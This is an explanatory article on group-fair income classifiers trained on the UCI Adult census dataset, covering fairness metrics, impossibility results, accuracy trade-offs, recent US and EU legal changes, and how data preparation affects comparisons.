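# Group-fair classifiers on the Adult income data: covariance constraints, adversarial debiasing and learned fair representations

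## The income prediction task and the measures of group fairness

Group-fair classification is a field of machine learning concerned with programs that sort people into two classes, such as likely and unlikely to repay a loan. It aims to keep the programs' decisions or mistakes from falling unequally on groups such as women and men. A program trained only for accuracy on past records may make more mistakes about one group than another, or give one group the favourable answer three times as often, because those patterns fit the records best. Researchers have developed several families of remedies. Covariance constraints limit the gap in error rates while the program learns. Adversarial debiasing trains the program against a second one that predicts each person's group. Learned fair representations rewrite the records so that the group is hard to recover. These remedies usually reduce accuracy,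 and measuring the reduction requires a common task and an exact definition of "unequal".

### The Adult data

The usual task uses the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* dataset (1996), which holds 48,842 records that Barry Becker extracted from the 1994 US census database. Becker kept people over 16 who worked at least some hours a week and had more than $100 of income. Each record describes one person by 14 features, including age, education, occupation, marital status, hours worked per week, race and sex. The task is to predict a label from these features, namely whether the person's income exceeds $50,000 a year. People with incomes above $50,000 form the positive class. Sex is the protected attribute, the variable that defines the groups for measuring fairness.

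Researchers use this prediction as a stand-in for decisions that matter, especially lending, although no actual decision depends on it. A positive prediction represents an approved loan, and a high earner misclassified as a low earner represents a sound applicant turned away. Fabris, Messina and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, searched 558 articles on fairness and counted 118 uses of Adult, compared with 81 of the next most used dataset, a set of risk scores for criminal defendants. A broader survey of methods, *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), found Adult in 77% of 341 publications.

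Adult is popular partly because the data come from real people, include protected attributes, and show a gap between groups in the share of high earners, which fairness methods can try to reduce. Fabris and colleagues explain that the rest is habit, since early and influential papers used Adult and later authors had every incentive to do the same. They also call the prediction task "contrived", which affects how far any result applies beyond the dataset.

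### From a score to a confusion matrix

A classifier is a rule that takes a person's features and returns one of two classes. Most classifiers get there in two steps. They first compute a score, a number that rises with the estimated chance that the person belongs to the positive class, and then compare it with a threshold. Logistic regression, one of the simplest, multiplies each feature by a learned weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

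score = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

Here x stands for the features, w for the weights and b for the constant. A person whose sum is 0.4 gets a score of about 0.60, which gives a prediction of "over $50,000" at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.7. Raising the threshold makes false positives rarer and false negatives more common.

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a logistic regression of this kind on Adult, once with a debiasing procedure and once without. The version without is an unconstrained classifier, trained for accuracy alone, and it makes a good worked example because the paper gives its results in full. They cover the 16,281 records that the classifier did not see in training. A confusion matrix is the table that sorts such results by true class and predicted class, here separately for each sex:

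| | Predicted $50,000 or less | Predicted over $50,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women earning $50,000 or less | 4,711 true negatives | 120 false positives | 4,831 |
| Women earning over $50,000 | 265 false negatives | 325 true positives | 590 |
| Men earning $50,000 or less | 6,907 true negatives | 697 false positives | 7,604 |
| Men earning over $50,000 | 1,194 false negatives | 2,062 true positives | 3,256 |

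The classifier is right about 14,005 people, an accuracy of 86.0%. Most people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so always predicting the lower class would be right 76.4% of the time. The classifier improves on that baseline by 9.6 percentage points, and an accuracy loss of one or two points from a fairness method should be judged relative to that gain.

The table also shows that the two groups differ before any classifier is applied. Of the 5,421 women, 10.9% earn over $50,000, compared with 30.0% of the 10,860 men.

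### Disparate treatment

Suppose that one changes a single entry in a person's record, from "Female" to "Male", and runs the classifier again. If the prediction changes, the classifier shows disparate treatment. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, write its absence as

P(ŷ | x, z) = P(ŷ | x)

where ŷ is the prediction, z the protected attribute and x all the other features. P(… | …) is the probability of what stands before the bar among the people described after it. In words: once the other features are known, learning the person's sex tells one nothing more about the prediction.

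A confusion matrix does not show whether a person's prediction would stay the same if only their recorded sex were changed, but the classifier's design can. Zhang and colleagues gave their model every column except a census weighting variable, so sex was one of the inputs. Unless the learned weight on sex is exactly zero, changing that entry shifts everyone's score slightly and flips the prediction for anyone close enough to the threshold.

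Deleting the sex column would remove disparate treatment in this formal sense, but it would fix very little else. Adult has a "relationship" feature whose values include "Husband" and "Wife", so a classifier without the sex column can still infer many people's sex. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and dismiss "fairness through unawareness" as ineffective because of them. The legal term also differs from the formula, because in law disparate treatment means intended or direct discrimination, while the formula uses only probabilities and does not account for intent.

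### Demographic parity and disparate impact

Demographic parity looks only at who gets the positive prediction. It holds when the share is the same in every group:

P(ŷ = 1 | z = woman) = P(ŷ = 1 | z = man)

The unconstrained classifier gives a positive prediction to 445 women (120 + 325) and 2,759 men (697 + 2,062). That is 8.2% of the women and 25.4% of the men, a gap of 17.2 points. The gap is calculated without regard to whether the predictions are correct. A classifier that made no mistakes would give positive predictions to 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men, a wider gap of 19.1 points.

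Disparate impact is the older, legal name for a similar idea: a rule that looks neutral but works out much worse for one group. Zafar and colleagues give its absence the same formula as demographic parity. Others use a ratio. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014) builds its definition on the "80 percent rule" of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), under which there is no disparate impact if

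P(ŷ = 1 | z = woman) / P(ŷ = 1 | z = man) > 0.8

On Adult the ratio is 0.32, far short of the threshold. The faultless classifier would have a slightly better ratio, 0.36, but a worse difference. Two papers can therefore rank the same two classifiers differently on "demographic parity" if one reports the difference and the other the ratio.

A ratio below 0.8 does not by itself amount to unlawful discrimination. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) objects to equating the two, and reproduces the hiring regulation that the 0.8 threshold comes from. Under that regulation, enforcement agencies will "generally" treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, they may look at a longer period or at similar cases elsewhere. An employer can also defend a disparity on grounds of business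 necessity.

US regulation is also changing. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the main US law against credit discrimination, removed the "effects test" from those rules and stated that the law does not recognize disparate-impact liability, according to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page. Two organizations sued over the change on October 29, according to Rouzer (2026), *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, a press release from a group that represents them. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind the hiring guidelines behind the four-fifths rule, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. These changes don't affect how the ratio is calculated, but a developer can no longer assume that a US regulator supports the 0.8 threshold.

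### Disparate mistreatment

When the true class is known, as it is for every record in Adult, one can also check whether the classifier makes mistakes equally often in each group. Zafar and colleagues coined the term disparate mistreatment for the case where it does not. Disparate mistreatment has five forms because there are several ways to count mistakes. In each, y is the true class (1 for income over $50,000, 0 otherwise), and the classifier is free of that form if the quantity is the same for women and men.

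- Overall misclassification rate, P(ŷ ≠ y | z): the share of all people in the group whom the classifier puts in the wrong class.
- False positive rate (FPR), P(ŷ = 1 | y = 0, z): among people who earn $50,000 or less, the share whom it predicts to earn more.
- False negative rate (FNR), P(ŷ = 0 | y = 1, z): among people who earn over $50,000, the share whom it predicts to earn less.
- False discovery rate, P(y = 0 | ŷ = 1, z): among people with a positive prediction, the share who do not in fact earn over $50,000.
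- False omission rate, P(y = 1 | ŷ = 0, z): among people with a negative prediction, the share who do.

The FPR and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both count the same false positives, but they have different denominators. For women, the FPR is the 120 false positives divided by the 4,831 women who earn $50,000 or less, which gives 2.5%. The false discovery rate is the same 120 divided by the 445 women with a positive prediction, which gives 27.0%. The FNR and the false omission rate likewise count the same false negatives but have different denominators.

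For the unconstrained classifier, all the rates come out as follows:

| Measure | Women | Men | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | 8.2% | 25.4% | 17.2 |
| Overall misclassification rate | 7.1% | 17.4% | 10.3 |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.7 |
| False negative rate | 44.9% | 36.7% | 8.2 |
| False discovery rate | 27.0% | 25.3% | 1.7 |
| False omission rate | 5.3% | 14.7% | 9.4 |

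The classifier's overall error rate is more than twice as high for men as for women, largely because few women in the data earn over $50,000. A rule that put everyone in the lower class would be wrong about only 10.9% of women but 30.0% of men. Compared with this rule, the classifier makes 35% fewer errors for women and 42% fewer for men, so by this measure men benefit more, even though their error rate is higher.

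Of the two rates that condition on the true class, the false positive rate is higher for men and the false negative rate is higher for women. A low-income man is almost four times as likely as a low-income woman to be wrongly predicted to earn more than $50,000. Among the 590 women who do earn more than that, the classifier misses 265, or about 45%, a larger share than among men. If a positive prediction meant getting a loan, both differences would disadvantage women, because men would receive more of the loans given in error and qualified women would be refused more often than qualified men.

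The difference in false discovery rates could be chance, because the gap of 1.7 points is smaller than its standard error of about 2.3 points, with only 445 women in the count. The FNR gap is less likely to be chance, at nearly four times its standard error. A lender that looked only at the people it had approved would find nearly the same share of mistakes among women as among men, and might conclude that there was nothing to fix.

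A classifier can avoid one kind of unfairness and still show another, as Zafar and colleagues illustrate with an invented example. Three men and three women walk past a police officer, and a classifier decides whom to stop on suspicion of carrying a weapon. It uses two features: whether the person has a bulge in their clothing and whether they are near a crime scene. One version ignores sex, so it avoids disparate treatment. However, it stops all three men and two of the women, which is disparate impact, and it catches both armed men but only one of the two armed women, which is disparate mistreatment. Another version stops two people of each sex and has the same error rates for both, but it does so by stopping a woman with a bulge in her clothing and not a man with the same features, which is disparate treatment.

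### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

Two of the five error rates, the FPR and the FNR, have become the standard pair. Hardt and colleagues define equalized odds as the condition that both are the same in every group, which they write in terms of positive predictions:

P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = woman) = P(ŷ = 1 | y, z = man), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 0, this means that men and women have the same FPR. When y = 1, it means that they have the same true positive rate, which is the share of high earners whom the classifier correctly identifies. They then also have the same FNR, which is one minus the true positive rate. A person's sex may be related to the prediction only through the person's true class, so two people who both earn over $50,000 have the same chance of a positive prediction whatever their sex, and so do two people who both earn less.

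Equal opportunity keeps only the half with y = 1:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = woman) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, z = man)

Equal opportunity requires that people who qualify for the good outcome, such as borrowers who would repay, have the same chance of getting it whichever group they belong to. It doesn't constrain what happens to everyone else. Because it is weaker than equalized odds, it usually reduces accuracy less. The unconstrained classifier satisfies neither condition. It finds 55.1% of the women who earn over $50,000 and 63.3% of the men who do, and this gap of 8.2 points violates both conditions. Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, which differ by 6.7 points.

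A classifier that makes no mistakes always satisfies equalized odds and equal opportunity, because its error rates are zero for everyone, but it may not satisfy demographic parity. A useless classifier can satisfy all three. The rule that puts all 16,281 people in the lower class has an FPR of 0% and an FNR of 100% for both women and men, so it meets the first two conditions. It also meets demographic parity, because it makes no positive predictions, and its accuracy is 76.4%. A fairness figure is therefore close to meaningless unless accuracy is reported with it.

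Hardt and colleagues extend equalized odds from predictions to scores. If the score is independent of sex among people of the same true class, then every threshold gives a classifier with equalized odds. Matching error rates at one threshold is a much weaker condition, since the rates can still differ at other thresholds.

They also point to a limit that these measures share. Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal opportunity are what they call oblivious: one can compute them from only the true class, the prediction and the protected attribute, without knowing the features or how the classifier works. For Adult, that means the eight counts in the confusion matrix. Outsiders can therefore easily check the measures, even on a system whose owner keeps its workings secret. But the measures can't show why a gap exists, because two situations that most people would judge quite differently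 can produce the same eight counts.

### Where a method can act

Methods for closing these gaps can change the data, the training or the finished scores. Pre-processing changes the data before a classifier learns from them, either by giving some records more weight or by replacing each record with a learned representation. Any kind of classifier can then use the result, though *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) notes that altering the dataset counts as intrusive. In-processing changes the training, as covariance constraints and adversarial debiasing do. Post-processing adjusts the trained classifier's output, for instance by setting a different threshold for each group, as Hardt and colleagues propose. Post-processing requires no retraining, but the decision-maker must know each person's group when making the decision, and Zafar and colleagues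 object that privacy or the law on disparate treatment may rule out using that information. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* counts 212 in-processing, 123 pre-processing and 56 post-processing methods in 341 publications.

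## Choosing which gap to close, and what closing it must cost

A developer who wants a classifier to treat women and men equally must first decide what should be equal: the share of positive predictions or the rates of error. Asking for both looks like the safe answer, but it doesn't work when the groups differ in their base rate, which is the share of a group that belongs to the positive class. Positive predictions go partly to people who earn over $50,000 and partly to people who don't, so in each group

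share of positive predictions = base rate × true positive rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR

Equalized odds makes the true positive rate and the FPR the same for women and men. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's then leaves

gap in positive predictions = difference in base rates × (true positive rate − FPR)

In the Adult test set, 10.9% of women and 30.0% of men are high earners, a difference of 19.1 points. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 55% of the high earners in each group and wrongly gives a positive prediction to 7% of the low earners in each group. It satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because its positive prediction rate is 9.2 points higher for men. Under equalized odds, this gap disappears only if the true positive rate equals the false positive rate, and then a high earner is no more likely than a low earner to get a positive prediction.

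### Trustworthy labels and suspect ones

Zafar and colleagues base the choice on where the labels come from. Labels often come from past human decisions, such as whom a manager hired, and nobody can establish whether those decisions were right. Equal error rates then mean only that the classifier agrees equally often for each group with decisions that may have been biased. Demographic parity doesn't use the labels, so bad labels can't distort the measure.

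Where the truth is known, Zafar and colleagues prefer to equalize error rates. A difference in outcomes may then be justified, for example by a difference in qualifications, and forcing outcome rates to be equal can mean turning away qualified people. They cite *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a promotion exam because of their racial pattern. Which error rate to equalize depends on who suffers from the mistake. They suggest the FPR for pretrial detention, since a false positive means locking up someone harmless, and the FNR for loans.

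Adult's labels seem trustworthy because they record income, not an official's judgment of what someone deserved. If the purpose were to estimate incomes, equal error rates would be the natural choice. But for lending and the other decisions that Adult stands in for, the label would have to show who merits the favourable outcome. Suppose a woman is paid $45,000 for work that pays a man $55,000. Adult puts her in the lower class, and a classifier that predicts this class for her scores a true negative. She is not counted in the FNR, so equalizing the FNR does nothing for her. An accurate label can still pass on the effects of unfair pay, and the test that Zafar and colleagues propose misses this because it checks only whether the label is correct.

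Demographic parity disregards the entire 19.1-point difference in base rates, including any part due to differences in working hours or occupation that some people would not call unfair. The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary, and moving it changes the base rates. Choosing a criterion for Adult therefore requires a judgement about what the prediction is for, and researchers who report a single criterion have made that judgement even if they never discuss it.

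### The impossibility results

The best-known dispute over error rates concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high-risk. The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both statements were true. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) showed that if two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect tool whose high-risk ratings are equally reliable for both must have different error rates for each.

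The proof needs one more quantity, precision: the share of positive predictions that are correct, or one minus the false discovery rate. In a group with base rate p, the true positives make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each true positive there are (1 − precision) / precision false positives. Dividing the false positives by the share of people in the negative class, 1 − p, gives

FPR = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − FNR)

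If two groups have the same precision and the same FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, and their FPRs cannot be equal. The exceptions are a classifier that makes no false positives and one that finds no true positives. An invented example with round numbers shows the size of the effect:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| High earners | 100 | 300 |
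| True positives, at an FNR of 40% | 60 | 180 |
| False positives, at a precision of 75% | 20 | 60 |
| Low earners | 900 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 2.2% | 8.6% |

To raise the women's FPR to 8.6%, the classifier would have to make 77 false positives among them instead of 20. Its precision for women would then fall from 75% to 44%.

Real classifiers on Adult behave in much the same way. The unconstrained classifier has a precision of 73% for women and 75% for men, and its false positive rate is 3.7 times as high for men. When Zhang and colleagues retrained it to make the error rates nearly equal, precision fell to 51% for women and rose to 78% for men. If a lender used the retrained classifier, about half of the women it approved would not qualify, compared with fewer than a quarter of the men.

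Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result about three conditions on scores, before a threshold turns them into predictions. Calibration within groups means that 60% of women with a score of 0.6 are high earners, and likewise for men and for every other score. Balance for the negative class means that low earners have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the positive class means the same for high earners. All three conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

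The reason takes only a little algebra. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate p. Let a be the average score of the low earners, and let b be the average amount by which the high earners' scores fall short of 1. Then

p × (1 − b) + (1 − p) × a = p, and so b = a × (1 − p) / p

The factor (1 − p) / p is 8.2 for women on the Adult test set and 2.3 for men. If low earners of both sexes have an average score of 0.05, high-earning women must average 0.41 below a score of 1, and high-earning men only 0.12 below. These shortfalls are equal only when the low earners' average score, a, is zero, in which case every low earner scores 0 and every high earner scores 1. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, draw this as two straight lines with different slopes that meet only at the origin.

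The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to a loan officer's estimates as much as to a neural network's. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that if the three conditions nearly hold, then either the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

One could keep the scores calibrated and equalize just one kind of error. Pleiss and colleagues tried this on Adult, aiming to make high earners' scores fall short of 1 by the same average amount for men and women. The women's scores were worse, and the method assumes they can't be improved, so it makes the men's scores worse by replacing those of randomly chosen men with the average for all men. Pleiss and colleagues prove that no calibrated method can equalize the shortfall with fewer errors. On Adult, the method equalized the shortfall without improving any woman's prediction, and it widened the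 gap in false positives.

### How much room small margins leave

These theorems require exact or nearly exact equality. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, reply that practitioners rarely need equality that strict, and that a gap of two, five or even ten points may be acceptable, depending on the use. They counted the combinations of precision, FPR and FNR that two groups could have at various base rates. As the permitted gap grew from zero to ten points, the count rose from 3,640 to 199,314. With a permitted gap of five points, they found many workable combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both base rates were near 50%.

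For FPR, FNR and accuracy they derive a formula. With a permitted gap of g in each measure and a base-rate difference of d, the workable share of all pairs of FPR and FNR is

4g / d − 4g² / d²

At Adult's difference of 19.1 points and a margin of five, this comes to 77%. That figure is less generous than it sounds, because it includes every pair whose FPR and FNR are within 52 points of each other, and half of those pairs belong to classifiers that do worse than guessing.

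Precision is the harder case, but a five-point margin leaves some room there on Adult too. Suppose a classifier finds half of the high earners in each group with a precision of 77%. By Chouldechova's equation, its FPR is 1.8% for women and 6.4% for men. The gap of 4.6 points is within the margin, so the classifier passes on all three measures. But a low-earning man is still three and a half times as likely as a low-earning woman to get a positive prediction. The gap in points is small because false positives are rare in both groups, and a test based on the ratio would reject the same classifier.

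Bell and colleagues also searched real records for a selection of people that would satisfy their limits on all three measures. In a Taiwanese loan dataset with base rates of 20.9% for women and 24.2% for men, such a selection existed at every size. In data from a Ukrainian German-language exam with base rates of 27.0% in rural areas and 8.6% in towns, which are close to Adult's, none existed at any size. The search could use the true outcomes to choose people, so a success proves that a suitable set exists, but a classifier would have to find it from the features alone.

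The reply weakens the claim that a developer must always give up one criterion entirely. Where base rates differ by only three or four points, as in the loan data, the theorems are a poor reason to give up on a second criterion. In Adult, base rates differ by 19 points and the positive class includes few women, so the dataset is close to the limit of the cases the reply covers.

### The least that demographic parity can cost

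The impossibility results concern conflicts between fairness criteria, but demographic parity also limits accuracy. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that the two groups' error rates under this criterion add up to at least the difference in their base rates.

Take one group and compare the number of positive predictions with the number of people who really earn over $50,000. Each false positive pushes the first number up by one, and each false negative pulls it down by one. The two numbers therefore cannot differ by more than the number of errors. If q is the share of positive predictions and p the base rate,

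error rate ≥ |q − p|

Under demographic parity q is the same for women and men. The women's error rate is then at least the distance from q to 10.9%, and the men's is at least the distance from q to 30.0%. If q is 20%, the distances are 9.1 and 10.0 points. Moving q closer to one base rate moves it away from the other, so

women's error rate + men's error rate ≥ 19.1 points

So at least one group has an error rate of about 9.5% or more. The bound holds for every classifier, even one with access to everyone's true income. Such a classifier could reach the bound exactly by labelling all the men correctly and wrongly labelling 1,035 low-earning women as high earners. Its overall accuracy would be 93.6%, the highest possible under demographic parity on this test set.

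The unconstrained classifier's error rates, 7.1% for women and 17.4% for men, sum to 24.5 points, which is above the bound of 19.1. The theorem therefore does not rule out a classifier with demographic parity that is at least as accurate as this one.

The bound does not show that parity can be reached on Adult without adding errors, because it counts only the errors that remain after false positives and false negatives cancel out. Among the women, the unconstrained classifier makes 120 false positives and 265 false negatives, and the bound counts only the difference of 145. Zhao and Gordon also give a version for imperfect parity, which subtracts the gap in positive predictions from the difference in base rates. For the unconstrained classifier, this gives a minimum of 19.1 − 17.2 = 1.9 points, while the actual figure is 24.5 points. The bound is too loose to show much about how many errors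 closing the gap would add.

Equalizing the shares of men and women predicted to earn over $50,000 can be expected to reduce accuracy. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier makes this prediction when it estimates that the person is more likely than not to earn that much. To equalize the shares, it has to give positive predictions to some women below the threshold or negative predictions to some men above it. If its estimates are sound, each such change is more likely to create an error than to correct one.

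Zhao and Gordon measured the cost with a neural network on a version of Adult that leaves out some records, where the base rates are 11.3% and 31.0%. They trained the network alone and then against an adversary that guesses each person's sex:

| Weight on the adversary | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 15.7% |
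| 5 | 3.2 points | 29.5 points | 16.6% |
| 50 | 2.8 points | 36.0 points | 20.1% |

Removing most of the gap lowered overall accuracy by 0.9 points, and removing the last 0.4 points of it lowered accuracy by another 3.5. The theorem requires a sum of only 16.5 points at a gap of 3.2, so it explains neither drop. The larger drop in the last row may be due more to the difficulty of training against a heavily weighted adversary than to any loss of accuracy that parity makes unavoidable.

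Equalized odds has no such minimum loss of accuracy, because a classifier without errors satisfies it. In practice it lowers accuracy because the features predict income imperfectly. Better features would reduce that loss, but the minimum for parity would stay at 19.1 points however good the data became. Published comparisons on Adult also find that parity lowers accuracy more than equalized odds does.

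### Whether the classifier may see sex

Whether the classifier may use a person's sex to make predictions is a separate choice. Leaving sex out prevents disparate treatment but does not remove the gaps. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the scoring rule does not use group membership, and the impossibility result still applies.

Zhang and colleagues built an artificial example in which blindness preserves the gap. Each person belongs to group 0 or group 1 and has a measurement u, which is one unit higher on average in group 1. The classifier has to predict a label that also tends to be positive more often in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned roughly σ(0.7u + 0.7r), where r is the group number, so it rewarded membership of group 1 directly. Deleting r leaves u, and u still favours group 1. Training for demographic parity produced roughly

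score = σ(0.6u − 0.6r + 0.6)

The weight on the group is now negative. It subtracts group 1's advantage in u, and what remains has the same distribution in both groups. A classifier without r as an input could not make this subtraction.

The objection to this formula is that it can treat two people differently purely because of their group. With a measurement of −0.5, a person in group 0 scores 0.57 and a person in group 1 scores 0.43, so at a threshold of 0.5 only the first passes. This is disparate treatment under the definition Zafar and colleagues use. People who defend the adjustment answer that u does not mean the same thing in both groups, and that ignoring this is also unfair.

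Zafar and colleagues take a middle course by using sex during training but not at decision time. The classifier can then narrow the gap only by changing how it weighs other features. On Adult, it might put less weight on being listed as a "Husband". No individual's prediction depends on their recorded sex, but the adjustment is less exact, since it helps men whose records resemble a typical woman's and hurts women whose records resemble a typical man's.

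The law affects this choice more than the choice of criterion. US credit law still bars lenders from discriminating by sex, as American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* notes, so a lower cut-off for women remains risky. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* removed disparate impact from the credit rules, effective July 21, 2026. Some states keep stricter rules, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. US lenders therefore face less federal pressure to close a gap, but as much legal risk as before if they use sex to close it. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* now lets providers and users of any AI system process specially protected personal data where strictly necessary to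 detect and correct bias. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they may do so only if synthetic or anonymized data would not suffice, and must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. The protected categories include ethnic origin but not sex, so the new permission matters more for tests by race. It covers only data processing, and equality law still determines whether a lender may decide differently for women and men.

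## Preparing the data and planning a sound comparison

Two papers that both report results on Adult may have used different data. Researchers choose which records to keep, which columns to use and how to turn words such as "Husband" into numbers, and many papers do not report these choices. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 262 prediction experiments. In 98 of them, they could not determine which features the classifier used, and in another 34 they had to guess.

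They also measured how much such choices matter, using records of a Portuguese bank's sales calls that nine papers had prepared in seven different ways. They trained 13 models on each version and ranked them by predictive performance and by the gap in equalized odds. The performance rankings largely agreed, with an average correlation of 0.75 between versions. The average correlation for the fairness rankings was only 0.04, so the fairest model in one version could be among the least fair in another. Part of this disagreement comes from the papers' choice of protected attribute, which was age in some and job or marital status in others. Papers on Adult that all use sex as the protected attribute should disagree less.

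### Which records to keep

Adult comes with an official random split into 32,561 training records and 16,281 test records. Results on this split can be compared with earlier results on the same records, but a method may do well on any single split by luck. Many researchers draw their own split instead. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) used 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing, and *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (2021) used 32,724 for training and 16,118 for testing. A single new split is just as subject to luck, and its results are harder to compare with earlier ones. The best plan is to report results on the official split and on several random splits, which show how much a result depends on the split.

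About 7% of the records lack a type of employer, an occupation or a country of origin. Dropping them leaves 45,222 records, 30,162 for training and 15,060 for testing. This is simple and suits every classifier, but it removes proportionally fewer high earners. Schelter, He and colleagues (2019) found in *FairPrep* that high earners make up 14% of the incomplete records in the training file, compared with 24% of the complete ones. Dropping the incomplete records raises the share of high earners in the whole dataset from 23.93% to 24.78%, according to *The Adult dataset*, the University of Toronto's copy of the original notes. In the test set, always predicting the lower class is 76.4% accurate with the incomplete records and 75.4% accurate without them. An accuracy of 85% is therefore 8.6 points above that baseline if they are kept and 9.6 points above it if they are dropped.

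The case for keeping incomplete records is that a real lender must also decide on incomplete applications. Country of origin is missing four times as often for non-white people as for white people, so dropping records affects groups unequally. Schelter and colleagues compared dropping the records with filling the gaps using either the most common value or a model's prediction. Classifiers were more accurate on the filled-in records than on the complete ones, probably because a larger share of the filled-in records belong to low earners, who are easier to classify. The effect on total accuracy is small, a rise of less than 0.4 points if accuracy is five points higher on 7% of the records. Including the records did not significantly change the ratio of positive predictions between white and non-white people. Schelter and colleagues did not test the gap between women and men.

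### Which columns to use, and in what form

The column "fnlwgt" is a survey weight. According to Hugging Face's *Adult Census Income Dataset*, the Census Bureau adjusts these weights to match independent estimates of the US civilian population outside institutions. Fabris and colleagues consider the column's precise definition unknown and its use in classification "unusual". Because it mainly reflects how the survey represents the population, it should add little accuracy as a feature, and most researchers have good reason to leave it out.

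One could still use the weights in testing, so that the error rates describe the population rather than the sample. The estimates would be less precise, however, because the weights range from 12,285 to 1,490,400. The 590 high-earning women in the test set would give about as much information as 450 equally weighted ones.

Most classifiers need numerical input. One-hot coding replaces a column of words with one column per possible value, which holds 1 for the people it applies to and 0 for everyone else. Adult's eight categorical columns have 99 values in total, so with the six numerical columns each person has 105 entries. *Fair Training of Decision Tree Classifiers* (2021) had 103 after dropping incomplete records. Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, merged rare categories and removed redundant columns, and *Transport-based Counterfactual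 Models* followed their procedure to get 36 columns. Merging helps with the rarer of the 41 countries of origin, where a classifier would have to learn a weight from a handful of people. It also discards details that might predict income or reveal sex, so it can change both accuracy and the gap. Removing "education-num" loses nothing, since it only repeats the "education" column as a number.

Scaling puts the numerical columns on a common range, usually by subtracting each column's mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so an age of 52 becomes 0.97. Without scaling, capital gains, which run up to $99,999, can dominate the other columns in any method that uses distances or penalizes large weights. Schelter and colleagues tested the effect of scaling on the 118 exam records from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. On unscaled data, logistic regression often had an accuracy below 50%, while decision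 trees did as well as before. The dataset is tiny, so the loss on Adult could be different, but scaling takes little effort and guards against it. The mean and standard deviation must come from the training records alone, because otherwise information about the test records leaks into training.

The sex column has to stay in the dataset to measure the gap between men and women, but the classifier need not receive it as a feature. *Learning to Ignore* (2021) compares a baseline that receives sex with one that does not. Both have an accuracy of 85%, and their gaps in positive predictions are 16 and 17 points. Leaving out sex has so little effect because other features, such as "relationship", still encode it. *Fair In-Context Learning via Latent Concept Variables* (2024) treats "marital status" as another proxy for sex, since it may depend on "relationship".

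Removing both proxies would hide sex better but would probably reduce accuracy more. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) mapped the dependencies between Adult's columns and found that "relationship" has direct links to many others. Working hours also differ by sex, so some information about sex would remain. Dropping proxies is itself a fairness method, so a researcher who drops them for a new method but keeps them for the unconstrained classifier can't tell which change narrowed the gap.

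### What a comparison must hold fixed

The choice of classifier can change accuracy more than a fairness method does. The notes from 1996 list error rates from 14.05% to 21.42% for 16 algorithms at their default settings. Each fairness method should therefore use the same base model. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (Sakata and Fukuchi, 2026) came close to this on Adult by giving five methods the same pretrained features and similar neural networks.

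The permitted gap must also be the same. Suppose one method has an accuracy of 84% with a gap of 5 points, and another has 85% with a gap of 10. Neither can be called better, because the second may have gained its extra point of accuracy by reducing the gap less. Most methods have a strength setting that trades accuracy against the gap, so the researcher should train each method at perhaps ten strengths and discard every setting that another beats on one measure and at least matches on the other. The remaining settings form the trade-off curve, which gives the accuracy at each permitted gap.

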